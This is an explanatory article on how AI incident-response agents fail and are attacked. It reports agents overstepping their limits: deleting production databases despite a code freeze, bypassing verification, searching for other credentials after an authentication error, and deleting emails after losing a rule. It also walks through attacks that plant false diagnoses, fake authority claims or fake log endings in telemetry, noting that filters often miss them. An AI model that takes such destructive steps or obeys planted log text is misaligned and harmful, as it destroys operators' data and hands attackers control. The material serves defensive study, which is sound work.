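When the database refuses a connection, the program that asked for it normally tries again. Retrying is sensible for a brief network fault, but it makes an overload worse, especially if several layers of software do it independently. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example with three layers above a database: code in the user's browser, a front end and a back end. Each layer makes three retries after its original request, which is four attempts in all. If every attempt fails, one click by the user produces

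4 × 4 × 4 = 64

attempts on the database. In the shop, one customer who presses "pay" could cause 64 database calls in this way. If the agent places a test order to check its repair and repeats the test until it has tried four times, its test alone could cause 256. These are worst cases, because the retries stop as soon as an attempt succeeds.

An overload may continue after its cause is gone. Google describes a service that handles 10,000 requests a second but whose servers begin to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because the remaining servers have to handle the traffic of those that have crashed. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load would have to fall to about 1,000 before the service could recover. If an agent causes an overload by changing a setting, changing it back may therefore not help.

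A failure is metastable if it sustains itself after its trigger has gone. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated one with a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients retry after four steps without an answer. The server caught up after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30, because the server was spending its capacity on retries, including retries of requests it had already served. The failure disappeared if clients waited longer after each retry, or if the server processed original requests before retries.

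Neither of those remedies is a typical emergency action, and the typical ones can help or do harm. A restart clears the queue of old requests, which may break the cycle. But it may also empty the program's cache of recent answers, sending far more requests to the database while it is struggling. An agent would have to determine which effect is stronger in the system it is repairing.

Metastable failures are uncommon. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a very large cloud provider, states that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or mitigate the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. But an agent with permission to restart and rescale services adds another source of the sudden changes that can trigger metastable failures.

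### Repairs that disappear and automations that collide

Some repairs last only until the next restart. Suppose the agent raises the pool size in the running order service but doesn't change the configuration file. Checkout works for three weeks, until routine maintenance replaces the pods. The new pods read the old value from the file, and checkout slows down again. The engineer who handles it may never have heard of the original incident. A restart can also trigger damage from an earlier mistake. If the agent introduces an error into a file that a program reads only when it starts, the error has no effect until the next start, and whoever restarts the program is likely to be blamed.

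The agent's repair may also conflict with other automation. Many companies keep their intended settings in a central store and run a controller that changes back any setting that differs. In the shop, such a controller would return the pool size to 20 soon after the agent raised it to 25. The alert would come back, and the agent might raise the setting again. Both programs would be working as designed, but if each change restarts the 12 pods, they would keep interrupting checkout.

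Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to components that are stabilising on their own but destabilise one another. They analyse an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. It monitored heartbeats, the regular signals that show a server is running. When a server's heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

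When some servers crashed, the others took over their work and became overloaded. The overloaded servers sent their heartbeats too late, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep almost immediately, but replacements took longer to wake. Meanwhile, fewer servers shared the work, and more of them missed their heartbeats. The replacements were also overloaded once they woke, and the number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

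The researchers designed a manager that delays the sleep command until replacements have had time to start. For a heartbeat timeout T, the delay has to satisfy

delay before sleep > time to wake a server + T

If waking a server takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager has to wait more than 70 seconds. This manager provably recovers from any such crash in a simplified model, where overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Real servers may take longer to settle. The rule still applies quite directly to an incident-response agent that takes slow pods out of service. The agent should get the replacements running before it removes any pods.

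### The AWS outage of October 2025

A large outage at AWS in 2025 combined most of these mechanisms, and the automation behind it did not use a language model. The fullest account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

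Because the addresses change constantly, AWS automated their upkeep. A program called the DNS Planner produced plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the work could continue if one copy failed.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before it started, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for the region, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan there, and the slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The second Enactor then ran its normal clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old, and deleted the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

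At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the deletion left DynamoDB's regional address empty, and programs could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB through it. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. Incident-response agents can make the same error whenever they inspect a system, form a plan and act on it minutes later. Human approval catches some bad plans but lengthens this delay, so an agent should repeat its checks immediately before it acts.

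AWS restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM, after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 PM. Much of the remaining trouble came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease, a registration that expires, for each physical server, and it could not renew these leases while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, there were so many leases to renew that they timed out before the software could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several remedies, engineers began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines at 4:14 AM, and all the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

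The recovery then caused a further failure. Network settings were backlogged, so new virtual machines started without them. Health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, alternately failed and passed, so the automation kept removing healthy machines from service and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity.

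At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM. The correct repair was to disable a safety mechanism for four and a half hours. Many operators would forbid an agent to do this, and in most incidents they would have good reason.

Some damage lasted into the next day. Automation in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired while new machines could not start. The affected databases were stuck halfway through the replacement, and AWS staff finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October.

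AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

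## Damage without an attacker: mistakes and overreach

Most reported incidents in which AI agents did real damage involved no attacker. Wang and colleagues, who simulated the Australian health-portal incident, also compiled a catalogue of public incident reports. In 72 incidents, an agent's own action did harm in real use, and in 62 of those nobody had attacked the agent. Only two were prompt injections. The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 incidents. These counts may overstate the share of accidents, because leaks caused by planted text are harder to notice than deletions.

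### Five decision errors

In most of these accidents, the agent was working on its assigned task and took a step that looked sensible. Five of the decision errors that Wang and colleagues define matter for incident response.

An agent picks the wrong target when it takes a suitable action on the wrong environment, database, file path or account. In an example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. In the shop, an agent short of disk space might delete a database called "orders-old" without knowing that billing still reads last year's orders from it.

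Unchecked authority means that the agent does roughly what the user asked but takes a high-impact step that a human process would limit or require someone to confirm. For example, a junior engineer would normally have to ask a colleague before rebuilding the order service's whole environment, but an agent with the same permissions and no approval step can start at once. The rebuild might be a correct repair and still close the shop for an afternoon.

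In goal overreach, an agent exceeds its permitted scope to reach its goal. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Another agent met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent did before the PocketOS deletion. Both agents were trying to remove an obstacle, as most repairs do, but someone had put these obstacles there on purpose.

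An agent can also break an explicit rule, sometimes because the rule is no longer in its context. An OpenClaw assistant managing a user's email had been told to suggest deletions but not make them. During the session it compacted its context, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version that omitted the instruction, and it then deleted more than 200 emails. The same can happen during a long incident with large logs. If an engineer tells the agent at 14:05 to leave billing alone, that rule may be missing from the model's input by 17:00.

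Finally, an attempt to recover from an error can do more damage than the error. Suppose the shop's agent enlarges the order service's connection pool and billing begins to fail. The agent then restarts the failing billing pods, which stops the invoice run halfway. Wang and colleagues assign only 2 of the 199 incidents they considered suitable for testing to this kind of damage. But when several causes apply, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so a mistaken deletion during a recovery can count as a wrong target instead.

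### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The user had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to the incident report, the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

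Wang and colleagues tested that explanation with ROGUE-AI, the framework behind their offline simulations. In their version, the agent works under a code freeze, and a user complains that a search for executives is broken in a demo application. According to a file in the project, preview, test and production share one database. The test suite recreates the table of executives whenever it runs, so running the tests after fixing the search, as most developers would, wipes 1,206 production records. The matched control differs only in that the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

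Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing, and neither did GPT-5.6-luna, in its 6 sessions or in 60 further ones. All the losses came from the other three models. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither lost any records in three sessions.

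A rule against changes does not obviously forbid running tests, which may be why the freeze only sometimes protected the records. The experiment suggests that a shared database can still cause this loss. It cannot show why the original agent ran its commands, because the researchers had no access to Replit's logs.

### What 108 replications found

Wang and colleagues started with 253 reports and used AI agents from several companies to check them and build 108 replications of 96 incidents. All but two replications have at least one control. After each session, ordinary code inspected the files, databases and messages to decide whether harm had occurred. The researchers define the effect of a hazard as

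Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the reported harm, H is the hazard, and ¬H is its absence. "Do" means the experimenters put the hazard in place or removed it themselves. This matters because hazards in real companies tend to come with other differences, such as harder tasks or poorer documentation, that could also cause harm.

GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (18%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions. Across the five models, the harm rate was 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without it.

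The control rate is very low partly because of the design. Before any tested model ran, a scripted reckless agent had to cause the harm when the hazard was present and not cause it in any control. In the Replit control, for example, an agent can run the tests any number of times without touching production. The controls therefore show that the hazard makes an ordinary step harmful, but they are not evidence that agents are careful when the hazard is absent.

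The table gives the results for the five decision errors. The rates are the lowest and highest among the five models.

| Decision error | Real-world harms, out of 72 | Replications | Sessions with harm when the hazard was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | 10 | 17%–21% |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | 19 | 29%–44% |
| Goal overreach | 10 | 9 | 21%–45% |
| Disregard of an explicit rule | 7 | 8 | 0%–30% |
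| Recovery that enlarges the failure | Not given | 2 | 0%–17% |

Harm rates depended less on the model than on the situation. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explain 2%. An operator may therefore gain more by removing a hazard than by changing models, though models can still differ a lot on a particular hazard, as they did in the Replit case.

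Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the reported harm in 89% of replications, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. With the five current models, 57 of the 108 replications (53%) showed harm, and only 32 of those showed a statistically significant effect. Another 23 showed harm that could be due to chance, and 2 showed harm but had no finished control session. The remaining 51 showed no harm.

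The researchers reached 89% by continuing to work on the 51 failures. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the harm in 23 of them without any revisions. The harm recurred in another 16 after revisions that gave the agent more turns, restored a detail of the original product or removed something the report did not mention. These results make the original reports more credible, but many of the results involve mistakes that the current models did not make.

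Little of the evidence comes from cloud operations. Only 2 of the 199 incidents suitable for testing came from that setting, compared with 67 from coding agents, and 10 of the 108 replications used simulated cloud tools. The results may also depend on the program around the model. The researchers tried ten replications of destructive actions in Codex CLI and Claude Code, and each model did harm in only 3 of 30 sessions.

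All six harmful sessions came from one case. A user's documents had moved to Apple's iCloud storage, which left empty placeholder files on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Copying files before deleting them is normally a precaution, and the placeholders passed the check the user had asked for. An incident-response agent that moves old logs off a full disk could make the same mistake.

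Newer models may cause less harm. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models. The comparison leaves out 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 with a set-up error.

### Warnings that name the hazard

Wang and colleagues changed one part of the situation at a time and reran the sessions to find out why agents took the harmful step. For each model, they chose the 7 to 11 replications in which it did harm most reliably, so the rate of harm was very high before they changed anything.

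| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85%–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length after each tool output | 83%–98% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67%–80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task does not mention it | 67%–100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17%–60% |
| A note after each tool output states the hazard but not its consequence | 58%–82% |
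| The note states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note stated that the tests drop the production database. Stating this consequence was important because an agent can read that two systems share a database without connecting this to the command it is about to run. In 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read a tool output that showed the hazard.

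These warnings work only for hazards that someone already knows about. If the shop's engineers knew that their tests would wipe production, they could change the tests instead. Warnings are more useful for hazards that a company cannot remove soon, such as the database that orders and billing share. The shop could attach a note to its database tool warning that ending old sessions may stop the invoice run.

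Wang and colleagues also examined 208 harmful sessions individually. They returned each session to the point just before the first harmful step, changed the situation in different ways, and had the same model choose again five times for each version. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. The most common causes were a task that asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and an agent that had never seen the hazard (53 sessions). Some sessions had both.

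In another 42 sessions, better information would not have prevented the harm, because the model kept taking the harmful step even when the latest tool output warned of the hazard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 22 of these sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. Only 14 of the 208 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated, so an agent that causes an accident like these will probably cause it again in the same situation.

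### Accidents compared with prompt injection

All five models did harm more often in the 48 replications without an attacker than in the 43 that involved untrusted instructions, the category that includes prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker and in none of the 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates were almost equal, at 29% and 28%.

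The result does not extend to attackers in general. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt attacks that used malicious tools, and these often succeeded. Counting all 60 replications with an attacker, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one. The comparison does show that protection against planted instructions covers only part of the risk. A filter for such instructions cannot catch an agent that runs an ordinary test suite on the wrong database, because that mistake involves no planted instructions.

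### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file.

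Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

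While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because removing the resources with the tool that had created them would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

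The command would have removed the duplicates if it had used the newer state file, but with the old one it removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the course platform. The command's text was the same in both cases, so a person who approved it from the text alone could not have seen the difference. A list of the resources it was about to delete would have shown it.

Wang and colleagues classify this as a wrong target. The recovery also made the failure worse, since the original mistake had left only some unwanted resources. The researchers could not reproduce the deletion in their cloud simulation, even with older models and revised builds. They suggest that reports of such cases describe the harmful command but too little of what the agent had read beforehand.

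The automated backups disappeared along with the database. AWS found a snapshot Grigorev could not see in his own console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

### Reports that need checking

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, says that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data". Its summary, labelled "AI generated", does not mention the recovery, although the entry is dated 7 March, eight days after AWS had restored the database.

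Some reports are wrong about the cause as well. Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare each of their 253 reports with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so a count based on headlines would have wrongly recorded the deletion as damage by an agent.

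A catalogue's contents also depend on who publishes incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, and 3 from an OpenAI post. This split probably reflects what the two companies disclose more than whose agents cause the most trouble.

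Sources disagree about what counts as the cause of a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, which makes this case closer to incident response than the Replit or DataTalks.Club cases. Gizmodo adds that Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator and could make the change without approval.

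Amazon blames user error, in the form of a role with misconfigured access, and says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says that the event interrupted only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called AI's involvement a "coincidence".

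The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that this disruption affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, since either a narrower role or a more cautious choice by the agent would have prevented the deletion. Amazon does not deny in its post that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. An engineer with the same role could have done the same, but no public evidence shows whether one would have. The replication by Wang and colleagues doesn't settle that question, because GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 repeated sessions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, a natural remedy for unchecked authority.

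### Vague instructions

Incident-response agents often start with very little instruction. An alert names a symptom, and an engineer may write only "restart the stuck one". Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how agents handle such instructions. They created 69 operational tasks, such as deleting a crashing pod or silencing a known alert, and based each on a real incident, a software vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

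The instructions for each task varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the target (four levels), and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one (two levels). This produced 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 instructions in total. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and agent program ran without human approval. Code compared the state before and after each run, then checked the differences against lists of what the agent was supposed to change and what it had to leave alone.

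Agents affected the wrong object or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often asked a question or stopped without acting. DeepSeek-v4 had the lowest rate when it acted (55.8%) but the highest across all runs (46.3%), because it acted in 83% of them.

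Agents made the most errors when the instruction was vague about the target. When it identified the target exactly, agents took the correct action and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. At the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" could fit several objects, that share was only 8.6%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible extent of the damage barely affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones.

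Agents exceeded the permitted scope most often on the tasks most like incident response. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the seven other areas. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates to shared mechanisms such as routing and quotas, where a change affects more than the named target. The 77.2% figure is less reliable because the paper gives the number of infrastructure tasks as seven in one place and three in another. The experiment also used imitation Kubernetes tools.

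Some agents asked for clarification instead of guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 38.3% of runs in one program and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. The rate also varied with the program running the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in 10.5% in OpenCode, an independent alternative. But if an agent starts automatically at night, nobody may be awake to answer its questions.

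These rates do not predict how often agents overstep in production. Ji and colleagues deliberately left some detail vague in all but one of the 32 versions of the instructions, and several of the models were small. Their advice that users name the exact target is good for routine maintenance, but during an incident people often don't know which part of the system is at fault until someone has investigated.

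### The wrong repair after the right diagnosis

An agent can identify the fault correctly and still choose a bad repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* using R2Act, the benchmark mentioned earlier. They created 302 incidents with eight types of fault in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that runs on Kubernetes. A model had to use the logs, events and measurements to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an operation and its target. The researchers had listed the valid repairs for each incident.

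The strongest results came from five models with retrieval, which adds relevant stored material to a model's input. They named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. The range already given for invalid repairs after a correct diagnosis, 39.5% to 62%, covers only these five models. Without retrieval, the invalid-repair range was 59.1% to 75.3%.

The models did well when the right repair was a restart or more capacity, with at least 92% valid repairs for crashed pods, overloaded processors and slow networks. They did much worse when the repair depended on a particular setting or connection. None of the five models produced a valid repair for any of the 96 incidents with DNS faults, although they named the right service in at least 88% of them.

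A repair counted as invalid in R2Act may still be harmless, or even effective. In 67.9% of the invalid plans, the model chose the wrong operation. In another 29.7%, the operation was plausible but the plan did not meet the benchmark's requirements, for instance by omitting a necessary detail.

Qi and colleagues also carried out one model's repairs on a live cluster, but they counted a repair as a success only if it was already on their list of valid ones. All 146 valid repairs restored the service. The published results do not show how many of the other 156 also restored it, or whether any of them damaged something else.

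The same paper compares the five models with a fixed table that assigns one standard repair to each type of fault. When the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, 59.9% of the table's repairs were valid. The best model reached 60.5% on the incidents it had diagnosed correctly, so even after a correct diagnosis, its choice of repair was hardly better than the table's.

The DNS results show how such an error could do damage. Suppose DNS fails in the example shop. The 12 order pods can keep working for a while because their connections to the database are already open. The agent correctly diagnoses the DNS fault but then restarts the order service, which is the right remedy for many other faults. The new pods now have to look up the database's address, the lookup fails, and the shop can no longer take orders.

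## Attackers who plant false evidence in logs and tools

In the DNS example, the agent chose a bad repair even though its evidence was accurate. An outsider can deliberately cause a bad repair by planting false evidence.

Attackers can put text into a company's telemetry because the company's programs copy in text from whoever uses them, such as the username in a failed login or the address of a page that doesn't exist. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes telemetry as a channel "that an adversary can write to". Telemetry still looks trustworthy because the company's own programs write it. Error logs suit an attacker best, because programs record the input that caused an error so that engineers can debug it, and incident-response agents look for errors.

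### From a failed order to a harmful repair

Suppose an outsider places orders that the shop's order service has to reject. For each one, the service logs an error that includes some of the outsider's text. The outsider words this text like an engineer's note, blaming the failures on the current version of a software component and recommending an older version, which has a known security flaw.

After enough failed orders, monitoring raises an alert, and the agent starts work. It searches the log for the failures and finds an explanation that fits them, so it installs the older version. The outsider then stops sending bad orders, and the alert clears. The agent's check seems to confirm the diagnosis, but the shop is now running software that the outsider knows how to break into.

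The outsider needed no password and did not have to know which model the shop uses. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) automated an attack of this kind in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (AIOps is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations). The attack requires that the target uses an AI incident-response agent, that it has a public interface, and that at least one telemetry record contains something that came through that interface. Almost any online shop meets the last two requirements.

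### Injected commands and false diagnoses

An injected command is an instruction that the agent's operator did not give, like the one in the delivery note to end all billing sessions. With a false diagnosis, the agent is still trying to repair the shop, but the planted text gives it a wrong cause and a harmful remedy that would make sense if the cause were real. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, because the attacker offers the agent an easy way to appear to finish its job.

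Many companies screen an agent's input with filters, classifiers trained to recognise text that tries to redirect a model. A false diagnosis contains no such text. It resembles genuine log messages, some of which also name a cause and recommend a different version. A filter cannot tell from the text that the diagnosis is false, because finding that out requires inspecting the component.

Pasquini and colleagues tested both kinds of text. They planted each of ten standard injected commands three times in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of the runs. The researchers then ran three filters on every line that reached the agent during the false-diagnosis attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted text, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%.

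### How often false diagnoses succeeded

The main experiment used three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site. Their only errors were those the attack caused. The researchers tested two agent designs, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious source of software, return to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and attacker's goal five times.

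The agent chose the attacker's remedy in about 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Most of the failed attacks were on the hotel site, where an outsider could write only to records of web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 trials in which the agent was making a scheduled inspection and no alert had occurred.

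Some agents added accurate details to the false diagnosis. One agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned, and included it in its explanation. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest. The study did not test human reviewers, but such details are a reason to doubt that requiring a tired engineer's approval would stop the attack.

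The 90% figure is the share of trials in which the agent's final answer matched the attacker's remedy. It does not measure damage. Another model judged whether the answers matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked. Both tested models are now old, and the applications had no defences against the attack in the main experiment.

### Commands disguised as company procedure

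*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on planted commands. It placed 32 malicious texts and 10 harmless controls in realistic AWS logs, error reports and build output. A few of the malicious texts were crude orders to override the agent's instructions. Others looked like routine operational advice and cited an invented procedure number. Each model saw each text five times, for a total of 160 malicious and 50 harmless trials per model. The test program intercepted the agents' commands, so none of them ran.

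The table shows the results when the agent's instructions allowed it to fix problems.

| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
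| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column shows that Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless text as after malicious text, so its 15.6% is not good evidence that the attack influenced it, although it did copy the planted command in 8.8% of trials. Some of the harmless texts were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made, and an agent that repeats such repairs is dangerous even without an attacker.

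Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, and it recognised the attack in 72% of trials. But it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 trials with malicious text and in none of the 50 controls, so the planted text probably affected its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the attacker's web address and then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

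When told to investigate but not repair anything, seven of the eight models issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials. Llama still issued it in 30%. Such an instruction helps, but a role without permission to make changes would have stopped Llama too.

The filters did badly here too. Prompt Shields and an open-source filter each caught 1 of the 32 malicious texts, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of tool calls at all. According to Shah, the filters detected the same texts when he removed the surrounding log format. So a filter can miss a planted command because of where it appears, in addition to missing false diagnoses that contain no command.

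Shah wrote the texts himself and identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, which he did not validate. His agents could also attempt any command, whereas commercial agents, which he did not test, may be allowed far fewer.

### Attacks on agents that only give advice

In a security incident, the intruder may want the responder to do nothing. The log records the intruder's requests, which are evidence of the break-in, but the intruder can include text in those requests that describes them as harmless. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Without access to tools, the model read invented security logs and labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

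An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry as benign, downplayed or omitted the attack in a summary, or recommended no action. The researchers tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on each of the three tasks, with 120 malicious entries per combination. The table gives the attack success rate with no defence, then the rate when the model could choose only from fixed answers and was told that log fields were untrusted.

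| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore instructions | 0%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% | 9%, then 1% |
| A false claim of authority | 68%, then 33% | 49%, then 24% | 34%, then 20% |
| A fake end to the log, with a verdict | 17%, then 16% | 96%, then 38% | 39%, then 10% |

The fourth kind, text made to look encoded, never worked. Restricting the answers gave the lowest average attack success rate, 11.8% compared with 26.6% for no defence. But against false authority in the labelling task, just marking the fields as untrusted worked better, reducing the rate to 15%.

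Summaries were the most vulnerable, and engineers use them to decide what to do next. If the shop's agent summarises a break-in as routine traffic, nobody isolates the affected machine. The agent has changed nothing, so a verifier that looks only for changes the agent made would report a clean run.

The study tested one small model at one point in time, using synthetic logs. Pandey and Bhujang also give a good reason not to apply old results to new models. They wrote a simple program that imitated a model's responses, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign when there was no defence, but the figure for the real model was 0%.

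### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads the telemetry, AIOpsShield removes text that outsiders could have written. It does this without judging whether the text is malicious, so a convincing false diagnosis is no more likely to get through than a crude command.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the researchers' attack tool against the system with a harmless marker in place of the malicious text. If the marker appears in a telemetry entry, an outsider can write to that entry. For each type of entry, the software prepares a template that separates the program's fixed wording from the outsider's text. A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs, and the researchers recommend that a person check them.

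Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares incoming telemetry with the templates and replaces each piece of outside text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always receives the same label, so the shop's agent could still see that one customer had caused 500 errors, but not what that customer had typed. Engineers can still read the original log.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With these in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. Pasquini and colleagues also ran 36 trials without an attacker to find out whether the missing text made the agent less useful. The agent succeeded in 18 without AIOpsShield and in 17 with it.

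That result is encouraging, but the 36 trials covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrong network port, and neither depends on what a customer types. If the shop's order service crashed whenever a surname contained an apostrophe, an agent that saw only "User#12" would miss the most useful clue.

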